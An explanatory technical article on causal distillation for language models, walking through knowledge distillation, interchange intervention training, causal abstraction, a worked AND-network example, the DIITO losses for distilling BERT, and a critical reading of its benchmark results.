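# Causal Distillation for Language Models: training a small model to copy the causal structure of a larger one

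## Distillation, interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal distillation trains a small language model to imitate a larger one. The small model learns to match the larger model's answers on ordinary text. It also learns to match them when part of each model's internal state is replaced with the state that the same model computes for a different sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the method in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* and tried it on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. They posted the paper in December 2021 and published it in July 2022 at NAACL, a large conference on computational linguistics.

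### From soft targets to DistilBERT

Large neural networks take a lot of compute to run. Distillation produces a network that needs less by training a small network, the student, on the outputs of a large trained network, the teacher. Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a group of models into one this way before Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

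Their starting point is that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A network looking at a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". The bare label "BMW" contains nothing of this, while the teacher's full list of probabilities (its soft targets) does. The trouble is that numbers so close to zero barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

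$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so differences among the unlikely answers have more effect on training. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for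 images of other digits.

They also suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it. This explains how knowledge can pass between networks of different sizes, but it leaves out the teacher's intermediate computation, which causal distillation tries to transfer.

The teacher in the Stanford experiments is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). They pretrained it mainly by masked language modelling, which hides 15% of the word pieces in a text at random and has the model predict them from the context on both sides. Users then fine-tune the model, training it a little further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Each layer computes a vector of 768 numbers, called a hidden state, for every word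 piece in the sentence.

The usual score for a model's word predictions is perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the correct word at the $i$-th of $N$ hidden positions, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\Big)$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, applied distillation to the pretraining stage. Their student has 6 layers and 66 million parameters, and it begins life as a copy of every second layer of its teacher. Its training loss combines three terms:

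- the ordinary masked language modelling loss, which compares the student's predictions with the hidden words;
- the distillation loss, which compares them with the teacher's soft targets;
- a cosine loss, which pulls the student's hidden-state vectors towards the direction of the teacher's.

DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, against 79.5 for BERT, and ran about 60% faster. Its GLUE score fell by 1.46 points when Sanh and colleagues removed the cosine term, and by 3.69 when they started the student from random weights instead of the teacher's. So DistilBERT gains a good deal from copying BERT's weights and hidden states, beyond what it gains from imitating BERT's outputs.

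### What matching hidden states can miss

Wu and colleagues objected that this kind of copying may make the student reproduce every aspect of the teacher's hidden states, including those that play no causal role in the teacher's output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network whose hidden state contains information the network doesn't use. The network adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its first hidden unit holds $i + j$, its second holds $i + j + k$ and its third holds $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. Anyone who inspected the first and third units would wrongly conclude that the network adds $i$ and $j$, then adds $k$ to the result. A student trained to match all three units would use part of its limited capacity to reproduce two values that don't affect the output.

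Conversely, two networks can hold the same value in corresponding places but use it differently in later layers.

It is unclear how much of BERT's hidden state is idle in this sense. Wu and colleagues wrote that matching "may" have this effect, but they did not measure it. In their version of DistilBERT's loss, the cosine term covers only the last layer, just before the output, where one would expect less idle information than in the middle of the network. The objection is a good reason to try another method, but it does not show that DistilBERT is defective.

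### Swapping internal states between inputs

To find out whether a stored value matters, one has to change it and observe the output. An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input but replaces its internal values at a chosen place with those the model computes for a second input, called the source input.

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose someone guesses that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds $z$. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6) the stored sum would be 9. If the guess is right, putting the source's activations at that location into the base run should yield 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 12 supports the guess, and outputs that match the prediction for every pair of inputs would establish it. The idle units in the previous example fail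 this test because swapping their activations doesn't change the output.

Interchange interventions have an advantage over overwriting a hidden state with arbitrary numbers, because the model produces the swapped-in values on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a theoretical treatment, suggests that restricting interventions to such values may be more natural for neural networks.

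The guess about the adding network consists of a simple model of the computation and an alignment, which is a claim about where in the network each step happens. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an alignment as a sorting of the detailed (low-level) model's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simple (high-level) model. Another group holds the low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model. This group matters for distillation because it means a simple model can omit parts of a complicated one without counting as unfaithful.

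Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the simple model correctly predicts the effect of every aligned intervention on the detailed one. The strict form in use here, constructive abstraction, goes back to Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Write $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when the variable $V$ takes its value from source input $s$. A high-level model $H$ is then a causal abstraction of a low-level model $L$, with respect to $V$ and an alignment $\Pi$, if for all $b$ and $s$

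$$\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \text{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))$$

where the right-hand side stands for the network's final answer, such as its most probable class, and not its raw scores. In causal distillation both models are neural networks, with the student in the place of $H$ and the teacher in the place of $L$.

Real networks rarely satisfy this for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of aligned interchange interventions on which the two models give the same output. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

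### A network that computes AND the wrong way

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 for True or 0 for False, and should answer True only if both are True. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2$$
$$h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$
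$$y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The answer is True when $y$ is above zero. The output $y$ is 0.05 for (True, True), −0.5 for (True, False), −0.45 for (False, True) and −1 for (False, False), so all four answers are correct.

The high-level model outputs $V_1$ AND $V_2$, where $V_1$ is the first input and $V_2$ is the second. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. With four base inputs, four source inputs and two places to swap, there are 32 interventions.

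Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and we swap the first variable. In the logical model, $V_1$ takes the value True from the source and $V_2$ keeps the value True from the base, so the output is True. In the network, $h_1$ takes the value 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.45 from the source, and $h_2$ keeps the value 0.05 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the base. The output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means False.

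The two small weights of 0.05 explain this result. Each hidden unit depends mostly on its own input, but a small weight makes it depend slightly on the other input too. On (True, True), the main weights add up to only 0.95, below the required 1, and the small weights raise the total to 1.05. The network therefore relies on connections that have no counterpart in the logical model to produce its one True answer. The swap above removes the contributions of both small weights, so the answer flips.

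The logical model outputs True for four swaps of the first variable. The last column gives the network's output after the training step described below.

| Source | Base | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | (True, True) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (True, True) | (False, True) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (True, False) | (True, True) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
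| (True, False) | (False, True) | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

An output of exactly zero counts as False, so three of the four fail. Swapping the second variable produces three more failures of the same kind. In total, six of the 32 interventions fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

That figure overstates how well the network matches the logical model. The logical model outputs False in 24 of the 32 cases, so a network that always output False would reach 75%. Interchange intervention accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline like this. Where the logical model outputs True, the network agrees in only two of eight cases, and in both of those the base and source inputs are identical, (True, True).

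Geiger and colleagues use failures like these as training examples, a method they call interchange intervention training (IIT). They perform the same swap in both models, take the logical model's output as the correct label, and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to bring its output closer to that label. One update on the swap worked out above raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012 and that of 0.5 to 0.5512. The bias goes from −1 to −0.9488, and the output weights from 1 and 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap now gives

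$$1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13$$

which means True. The other five failures disappear as well, none of the 26 agreements breaks, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The two leaks are still there at 0.05, because the inputs feeding them were zero in this swap and the update left them alone, but the network no longer needs them. (That a single step repairs everything owes a lot to the size of the network. Nobody should expect it of BERT.)

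The network gives the same answers to all four inputs before and after the update. No test of its ordinary behaviour could have shown which of the two mechanisms it was using, because no input produces the state that exposes the difference, $h_1 = 0.45$ together with $h_2 = 0.5$. The faulty mechanism does no harm here, since there are no other inputs. But a language model is given sentences that no test set contained, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post on this line of research warned that a model with perfect test behaviour and imperfect interchange intervention accuracy may hide this kind of problem. The output loss in standard distillation does not protect against it, because it compares student and teacher only when no internal values have been swapped.

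## How the causal distillation objective works and what it guarantees

Wu and colleagues keep the three losses of DistilBERT and add a fourth, the distillation interchange intervention training objective (DIITO), which compares the student and teacher while both run with swapped internal values. The teacher is the 12-layer BERT, whose weights stay fixed, and the students have 3 or 6 layers.

### One training step

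A training step goes like this:

1. Draw two sentences at random from the training text. One is the source input and the other is the base input.
2. Pick at random one student layer that has a counterpart in the teacher, and pick 30% of the token positions. (Tokens are the word pieces that BERT reads.) In the standard version the positions form one unbroken run.
3. Run the teacher on the source and store its hidden states at the corresponding layers and positions. Then run it on the base with the stored states written over its own, and keep its predictions for the hidden words.
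4. Do the same with the student, at the chosen student layer.
5. Compute the DIITO loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Add the three standard losses and update the student's weights.

Each model receives only its own hidden states in the swap, so the swap would work even if the teacher's and student's states had different sizes. The cosine loss in DistilBERT requires the sizes to match.

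Wu and colleagues illustrate the step with a six-layer teacher and a three-layer student, where the student's layer 2 corresponds to the teacher's layers 3 and 4. The base sentence is "I ate some …", with the last word hidden, and the source is "The water … solid", with the verb hidden. The swap replaces the vector for the second token of the base sentence, "ate", with the vector for "water". After the swap, the teacher's top prediction for the base sentence's hidden word is "pizza", and the student's is "salad".

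"Pizza" is the target only because the teacher predicted it. There is no sentence to check the answer against, so neither word is correct in the usual sense. The update moves all the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the words the teacher ranked lower.

In the teacher, the swap covers layers 3 and 4. Inserting the "water" vector at layer 4 overwrites any effect the layer 3 swap had on that position. The layer 3 swap still affects the other positions, because each layer of BERT mixes information between tokens.

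The update changes how the student processes both sentences. Gradient descent works backwards from the loss to compute how each weight contributed to it. It follows a single path down to the swapped layer, where the path splits because most of the vectors came from the base sentence and the "water" vector came from the source. The swapped-in vector stays connected to the computation that produced it, so the gradient continues down both branches. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this joined computation a "Frankenstein" graph. Geiger and colleagues point out that the weights below the swap receive two updates, one through each input, because those layers processed both sentences.

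The student thus learns to use a "water" vector as the teacher would when it is swapped into another sentence, and to produce a "water" vector that has the right effect there. If the algorithm treated the swapped-in vector as a fixed list of numbers, the student would not learn to produce such a vector. The algorithm computes no gradients for the teacher.

The causal objective requires extra computation because every training step runs both models on two sentences. Training for three passes through WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens, took about nine hours on four Nvidia A100 chips.

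### The losses

Write $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ for the student's and teacher's predictions on input $x$, $y$ for the hidden words, and $h_S(x)$ and $h_T(x)$ for the hidden states in the last layer. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a list of probabilities fits a target, and $\widetilde{\text{CE}}$ is the version that uses a temperature, as in Hinton's method. COS is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The three losses from DistilBERT are then

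$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = \sum_{x} \text{CE}\big(S(x),\, y\big)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{x} \widetilde{\text{CE}}\big(S(x),\, T(x)\big)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cos}} = \sum_{x} \text{COS}\big(h_S(x),\, h_T(x)\big)$$

The new loss has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, with swapped runs in place of ordinary ones. For a set $N$ of student states and the corresponding teacher states $\Pi(N)$,

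$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIITO}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \widetilde{\text{CE}}\big(\text{IntInv}(S, b, s, N),\ \text{IntInv}(T, b, s, \Pi(N))\big)$$

Wu and colleagues also tried an optional fifth loss, which applies the cosine comparison to the last-layer states $h'_S$ and $h'_T$ that the two models compute during the swapped runs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIITO-Cos}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{COS}\big(h'_S(b,s),\ h'_T(b,s)\big)$$

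All the losses have equal weight. An example command in the released code's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms' index page *Causal-Distill*, sets the four main weights to 0.25 each and the optional one to zero.

Every version of DIITO keeps $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cos}}$, which matches the student's last-layer hidden states to the teacher's, even though Wu and colleagues objected to matching hidden states. The fifth loss adds more matching of the same kind. The experiments therefore test DIITO only as a supplement to hidden-state matching, not as a replacement for it.

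### Which layers correspond

An alignment has to specify which teacher layers stand behind each student layer. Token positions are easy, since both models read the same tokens and position $j$ in one corresponds to position $j$ in the other. Let $S_i^j$ be the student's hidden state in layer $i$ at position $j$, let $T_i^j$ be the teacher's, and let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the numbers of layers. Wu and colleagues tested three alignments:

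- **FULL** covers every student layer and gives each one a block of consecutive teacher layers. In the paper's formula, the block for student layer $i$ starts at teacher layer $4i$ and is $L_T/L_S$ layers long.
- **MIDDLE** pairs one student layer with one teacher layer, each halfway up: $\Pi(S_{\lfloor L_S/2 \rfloor}^j) = \{T_{\lfloor L_T/2 \rfloor}^j\}$.
- **LATE** pairs the student's first two layers with two layers near the top of the teacher: $\Pi(S_1^j) = \{T_{L_T-2}^j\}$ and $\Pi(S_2^j) = \{T_{L_T-1}^j\}$.

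The formula for FULL is correct only for the three-layer student. Counting from 0, it maps that student's layers to teacher layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, using each of the twelve once. For the six-layer student, each block has two layers, but the blocks still start four apart. The student's second layer would therefore map to teacher layers 4 and 5, skipping 2 and 3, and its fourth would map to layers 12 and 13, which do not exist. The multiplier should presumably be $L_T/L_S$, which is 4 for the three-layer student and 2 for the six-layer one. This matches the pizza example, where the second of three student layers corresponds to the third and fourth of six teacher layers. It also matches *Few-Shot Causal Distillation*, a Stanford course report by Starshak with Zhengxuan Wu as external mentor, in which each layer of the six-layer students corresponds to two teacher layers.

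The error in the printed formula may not have affected the experiments, because the released code doesn't depend on that formula. It reads the alignment from a file, and the example command uses a file made for a six-layer student.

LATE is a strange alignment because the student's first layer, one step after the raw word vectors, has to play the same causal role as a state that BERT reaches after about ten layers. Even so, the LATE students' average GLUE scores came within half a point of the others'. Wu and colleagues chose a correspondence and trained the student to fit it, rather than looking for places where student and teacher already resembled each other. The choice seems to have mattered less than one would expect if the benefit came from a natural match between layers.

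### The student as the high-level model

Interchange intervention training, as Geiger and colleagues designed it, starts from a high-level model that a person wrote and fully understands. For the AND network, that model was a logical rule. In one of their larger experiments, the network is given four handwritten digits in a grid, and the high-level model is a short program that uses the top-left digit to decide which of the other three to report. Training changes the network to match the fixed program, so if it succeeds, the program explains how the network computes its answer.

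DIITO swaps these roles, so the fixed model is now the low-level one (the teacher) and the model being trained is the high-level one (the student). This hardly affects the training code, since in both cases the fixed model supplies the targets and the other receives the gradients. But it changes what success would mean, because the structure that DIITO transfers is whatever BERT does, which nobody has written down as an algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the causal model in the earlier uses as symbolic, and the one in distillation as "essentially just an alignment between the hidden representations in two neural models".

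A perfect DIITO student would be a smaller network whose aligned states have the same effects as BERT's. It would be just as opaque, so a person couldn't read it as an explanation of BERT. It could still help someone trying to understand BERT, because findings about the aligned parts of the three-layer student would carry over to the twelve-layer model.

Wu and colleagues changed their description of the method's goal between versions of the paper. In the December 2021 abstract, the method pushes the student to become "a simpler model with the same causal structure" as the teacher. The published abstract has "a faithful model with simpler causal structure". The later wording is better because a three-layer network can't literally have the same causal structure as a twelve-layer one, and causal abstraction allows the simpler model to leave things out. "Faithful" is still a strong word, though.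 In both versions the objective "pushes" the student towards this relation, which describes the direction of training but leaves open whether the student gets there.

### What zero loss would guarantee

Geiger and colleagues prove a theorem about interchange intervention training. It assumes that the loss is never negative and is zero only when the two models' outputs agree. If the total loss over all pairs of base and source inputs is zero, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one. This is because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so the outputs must agree for every pair, which is the definition of causal abstraction given earlier.

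The proof holds whichever of the two models is trained, so it also applies to DIITO. If a student had zero loss, swapping any of its aligned states would produce exactly the same predictions as the corresponding swap in the teacher. The student would also match the teacher on ordinary text, because a swap between two copies of the same sentence changes nothing.

The guarantee covers only the swaps in the sum, so it does not extend to text outside the corpus. A corpus of a million sentences has a trillion ordered pairs, but three passes with one partner per sentence would use only about three million of them. Each pair also allows many choices of layer and token positions, and a training step uses only one.

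The guarantee also covers only the representations that the alignment matches. Under MIDDLE, zero loss would mean that the student's halfway state has the same effects as the teacher's, but the student's layers on either side could still work quite differently from the teacher's. Even under FULL, each swap replaces whole vectors in a single student layer, so the guarantee would not extend to smaller parts of a vector, such as individual numbers, or to swaps in two student layers at once.

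There is a further catch, which is a deduction from the formulas and not a result in either paper. Cross-entropy against soft targets does not go down to zero. If $p$ is the teacher's list of probabilities and $q$ the student's, then

$$\text{CE}(q, p) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the teacher's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The student has no influence on $H(p)$.

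Suppose the teacher gives "pizza" a probability of 0.5, "salad" 0.3 and "bread" 0.2. A student that copies these probabilities exactly has a loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. A student that swaps the first two has a loss only about a tenth higher, 1.13, even though it now prefers "salad". For the theorem to apply to DIITO, "zero loss" has to mean zero divergence, which is the loss minus the teacher's entropy.

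No student in the experiments can have reached zero divergence on all swaps, because it would then make the same predictions as its teacher on ordinary text, and BERT predicts hidden words better than any of its DIITO students. The theorem does not apply when the loss is merely low, because a low average can include pairs on which the models disagree completely. However, if only the top words have to agree, a student could be a causal abstraction of its teacher without zero divergence. The AND network was such an abstraction after its update, when its loss was still above zero. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a good property of the method, since they do not expect losses to reach zero in practice.

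### States that no sentence produces

After the swap in the pizza example, the model has a vector for "water" alongside vectors for "I" and "some" that it computed from a sentence about eating. No sentence would produce this combination. One can fairly object that a model's behaviour in such a state is an accident that has no bearing on how it handles language, so a student shouldn't use capacity to copy it.

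One reply is that the model does at least compute the swapped-in values for some actual input. Another is that a causal structure consists of facts about what would happen under interventions. Natural inputs could not expose the faulty mechanism in the AND network, so a method that used only natural states would have missed it.

The first of these replies covers the individual parts of a swapped state but not their combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining parts of natural states almost inevitably produces some states that are not natural. (Christopher Potts, one of the inventors of causal distillation, is a co-author.) For example, suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, with one state at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Taking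 the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The proof is about coordinates of a single vector, but it plausibly applies to DIITO too if all the vectors in a layer are treated as one long vector, 30% of which the swap replaces.

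Grant and colleagues found such drift with three common methods, including a form of interchange intervention in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because an unnatural state is harmless for most purposes if the later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about it. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They give a toy circuit in which an intervention flips the decision from class B to class A, as the experimenter predicted, but does so by switching on a unit that stays at zero for every natural example of either class.

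*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts. Liu and Chen then used gradient descent to search for interventions that would change the pronoun a model predicted. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual units outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range, and the figure was 0.0% for plain swaps of a whole vector.

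This is encouraging for DIITO, since plain swaps are the closest thing in that study to what it does, with two reservations. First, Liu and Chen swapped between prompts that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", while DIITO pairs unrelated sentences, which differ far more. Second, their check detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the more visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that succeeded through pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is new. The telltale state of the AND network was of this in-range kind, with two ordinary values that never occur together.

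DIITO also carries a risk that these studies did not examine, because they tested interventions on networks that were already trained, whereas DIITO trains the student on the swapped states. In principle, the student could learn to match the teacher's answers after a swap through a pathway that is inactive on normal text. It would then have a low DIITO loss without sharing the teacher's mechanism for processing normal text.

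Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy, an extra loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this brought swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it. The extra loss would be hard to use in DIITO, which has no high-level model with labelled variables to determine which states have the same meaning.

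A simpler idea is to choose source sentences that resemble the base. Starshak tried this by randomly replacing 30% of the base sentence's tokens to make each source. The six-layer students, trained on single tasks with a tenth of the usual data, beat ordinary DIITO students on three of four tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, they reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for ordinary DIITO and 86.8% for distillation without DIITO.

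Starshak also removed the source sentence and mixed random noise into the hidden states of both models. Even with these unnatural states, the student scored 89.2% on SST-2, the only task on which Starshak tried noise. If this result holds up, much of the gain on this task comes from training the student to respond as the teacher does to any shared disturbance, and little depends on what the swapped-in state means. Starshak ran only a few tests of each strategy.

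## Benchmark results for the distilled BERT students

Students trained with DIITO scored higher than students trained without it on nearly every test that Wu and colleagues ran. The gains are modest, and the experiments do not show that transferring causal structure produced them.

### Set-up and main results

Every student starts with weights copied from some of BERT's layers and is trained for three passes over WikiText's 0.1 billion tokens. The fair baseline is a set of students that Wu and colleagues trained on WikiText with only the three DistilBERT losses, which I will call the standard students. The released DistilBERT is a poor baseline because it was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books.

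The researchers distilled each kind of student three times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times, so the perplexities are averages of three runs and the other scores are averages of 15. All the scores come from development sets, the labelled examples used to compare versions of a model before a final test.

Three benchmarks accompany perplexity:

- GLUE, here the average of eight of its nine tasks. (Without the ninth, WNLI, the released DistilBERT scores 79.59 and not 77.0.)
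- SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a person gave.
- CoNLL-2003, in which the model finds names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its F1 score combines the share of names found with the share of the model's finds that are correct.

Standard deviations are in brackets. The table corrects two entries of the published one, for reasons given below.

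| Model | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD exact match | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 10.27 | 82.75 | 80.80 | 96.4 (corrected) |
| Released DistilBERT, 6 layers | 17.48 | 79.59 | 77.70 | 93.10 |
| **Six layers, WikiText** | | | | |
| Standard | 15.69 (1.51) | 75.80 (0.42) | 70.23 (0.75) | 92.12 (0.23) |
| DIITO, MIDDLE | 14.32 (0.12) | 76.71 (0.47) | 71.93 (0.31) | 92.47 (0.19) |
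| DIITO, LATE | 14.93 (0.23) | 76.80 (0.34) | 71.47 (0.28) | 92.36 (0.27) |
| DIITO, FULL | 13.59 (0.25) | 76.67 (0.21) | 71.96 (0.29) | 92.35 (0.24) |
| DIITO, FULL with extra cosine loss | 13.45 (0.19) | 77.14 (0.37) | 71.94 (0.31) | 92.35 (0.24) |
| **Three layers, WikiText** | | | | |
| Standard | 29.51 (0.32) | 67.42 (1.10) | 56.50 (corrected) | 88.89 (0.29) |
| DIITO, MIDDLE | 26.04 (0.93) | 69.30 (1.08) | 58.74 (0.69) | 89.69 (0.18) |
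| DIITO, LATE | 25.97 (0.63) | 69.01 (1.69) | 58.75 (0.49) | 89.82 (0.18) |
| DIITO, FULL | 24.85 (0.58) | 69.36 (0.87) | 58.72 (0.67) | 89.67 (0.16) |

Two more six-layer variants of FULL, which swap scattered or masked tokens instead of a run of consecutive ones, scored about the same as the others.

Wu and colleagues summarise the six-layer results as gains of 1.77% on GLUE, 2.46% on SQuAD and 0.38% on CoNLL. These gains are relative (on GLUE, 77.14 / 75.80 = 1.0177). In points, they are 1.34, 1.73 and 0.35. Their perplexity figure, −2.24, is a plain difference. The three percentages come from three different students, because the variant with the extra cosine loss did best on GLUE, plain FULL on SQuAD and MIDDLE on CoNLL. Picking the best of six variants for each benchmark slightly overstates the method's benefit, though every variant clearly beat the standard student on GLUE and SQuAD.

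The GLUE gain is about three times the standard deviation of either student. The CoNLL gain is only about 1.5 times the standard student's standard deviation, so I would not rely on it much. The 15 runs also come from only three distilled students, so they are less informative than 15 independent runs.

The perplexity of the six-layer standard student varied far more between seeds (1.51) than that of any DIITO student (at most 0.25). One bad run out of three could cause this, in which case the other two would have perplexities a little under 15, and DIITO's typical advantage would be between 1 and 1.5, not 2.24.

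Perplexity on WikiText is also a poor guide to general ability here. The six-layer standard student has a lower perplexity than the released DistilBERT, 15.69 versus 17.48, but does worse on all three other benchmarks. The student has an advantage on the perplexity test because it was trained on the same kind of text.

### Two errors in the published table

The three-layer standard student has an exact match of 56.50 on SQuAD, according to the December 2021 version of the paper, so DIITO improves the score by about 2.2 points. The published table wrongly gives 26.04 (0.93), which would mean that DIITO more than doubled the score. The table lists the same two numbers in the next row as the perplexity of the MIDDLE student. Both versions give the standard student an F1 of 68.38, only about two points below the DIITO students', which fits the smaller gain.

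The other error affects a claim in the text by Wu and colleagues that their best student on CoNLL slightly surpassed its teacher, 92.47 to 92.40. The original BERT paper by Devlin and colleagues reports an F1 of 96.4 on the development set and 92.4 on the test set. The 2022 table lists 96.4 as the teacher's accuracy and 92.4 as its F1, so the claim compares the student's development score with the teacher's test score. On the development set, the student is almost four points behind the teacher.

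Even that comparison is imperfect. Devlin and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, which help to identify names, and gave it as much of the surrounding document as they could. The example commands for the causal distillation code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, use the version that ignores capitals. A proper test would have required fine-tuning that version of the teacher in the same way as the students.

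### Which tasks supply the GLUE gain

A gain on one task can raise the average over all eight, so the next table gives each DIITO student's gain on each task, in points, over the standard student of the same size. The gains are calculated from the scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Three layers, FULL | Six layers, FULL | Six layers, FULL with extra cosine loss |
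|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | +2.23 | +3.00 | +4.74 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | +9.82 | +0.86 | +1.29 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | +1.30 | +0.71 | +0.73 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | +0.93 | +0.81 | +1.07 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | +0.69 | +0.32 | +0.35 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | +0.45 | +0.63 | +0.94 |
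| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | +0.20 | +0.72 | +0.73 |
| RTE | as MNLI, with far fewer examples | −0.06 | −0.15 | +0.84 |
| Average | | +1.94 | +0.86 | +1.34 |

STS-B accounts for 63% of the three-layer student's gain, and CoLA accounts for 44% of the best six-layer student's gain. Both tasks use correlations as scores, which can change a lot when a weak model improves a little. CoLA is also known to be erratic, and Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, leave it out of a comparison of earlier results because it is "highly sensitive".

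The gains on the four tasks with the most training examples (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2) are small, between 0.3 and 1.3 points, but all twelve are positive, which I find more convincing than the average.

Wu and colleagues compared standard distillation with FULL for students of several depths and found that the smallest gained most on GLUE. The three-layer student's average gain is more than twice the six-layer student's. Without STS-B, the two gains are 0.82 and 0.86 points, so the larger gain for the three-layer student comes from that one task.

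### "97% of performance" with 97% less data

Wu and colleagues conclude that DIITO performs "on-par" with the released DistilBERT, keeping 97% of its GLUE performance while using 97% less training data. Both percentages are correct, since 77.14 is 96.9% of 79.59 and 0.1 billion is about 3% of 3.3 billion. But the standard student, trained on the same small corpus, already keeps 95.2%, so DIITO adds less than two percentage points.

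DIITO recovers about a third of the loss from using less data. The standard student is 3.79 points behind the released DistilBERT, and the best DIITO student is 2.45 behind. This comparison is more informative than a ratio of raw scores, which makes almost any model look good because guessing on a two-way task earns about 50. The remaining gap isn't much smaller than the 3.16 points between DistilBERT and BERT, so "on par" is a generous description. On SQuAD, the best DIITO student keeps 93% of DistilBERT's exact match.

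The saving also applies only to distillation. BERT learned from the full 3.3 billion tokens, and the students start with some of its weights. A six-layer BERT that Devlin and colleagues pretrained on the full data without a teacher reached 81.9% on MNLI and 91.3% on SST-2, compared with 79.7% and 90.3% for the best DIITO student.

DIITO produces a student that takes little compute to train. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours, while a DIITO student took about 36 chip-hours on the faster A100. Most of that reduction comes from using a smaller corpus, WikiText, and standard distillation on the same corpus would reduce compute too.

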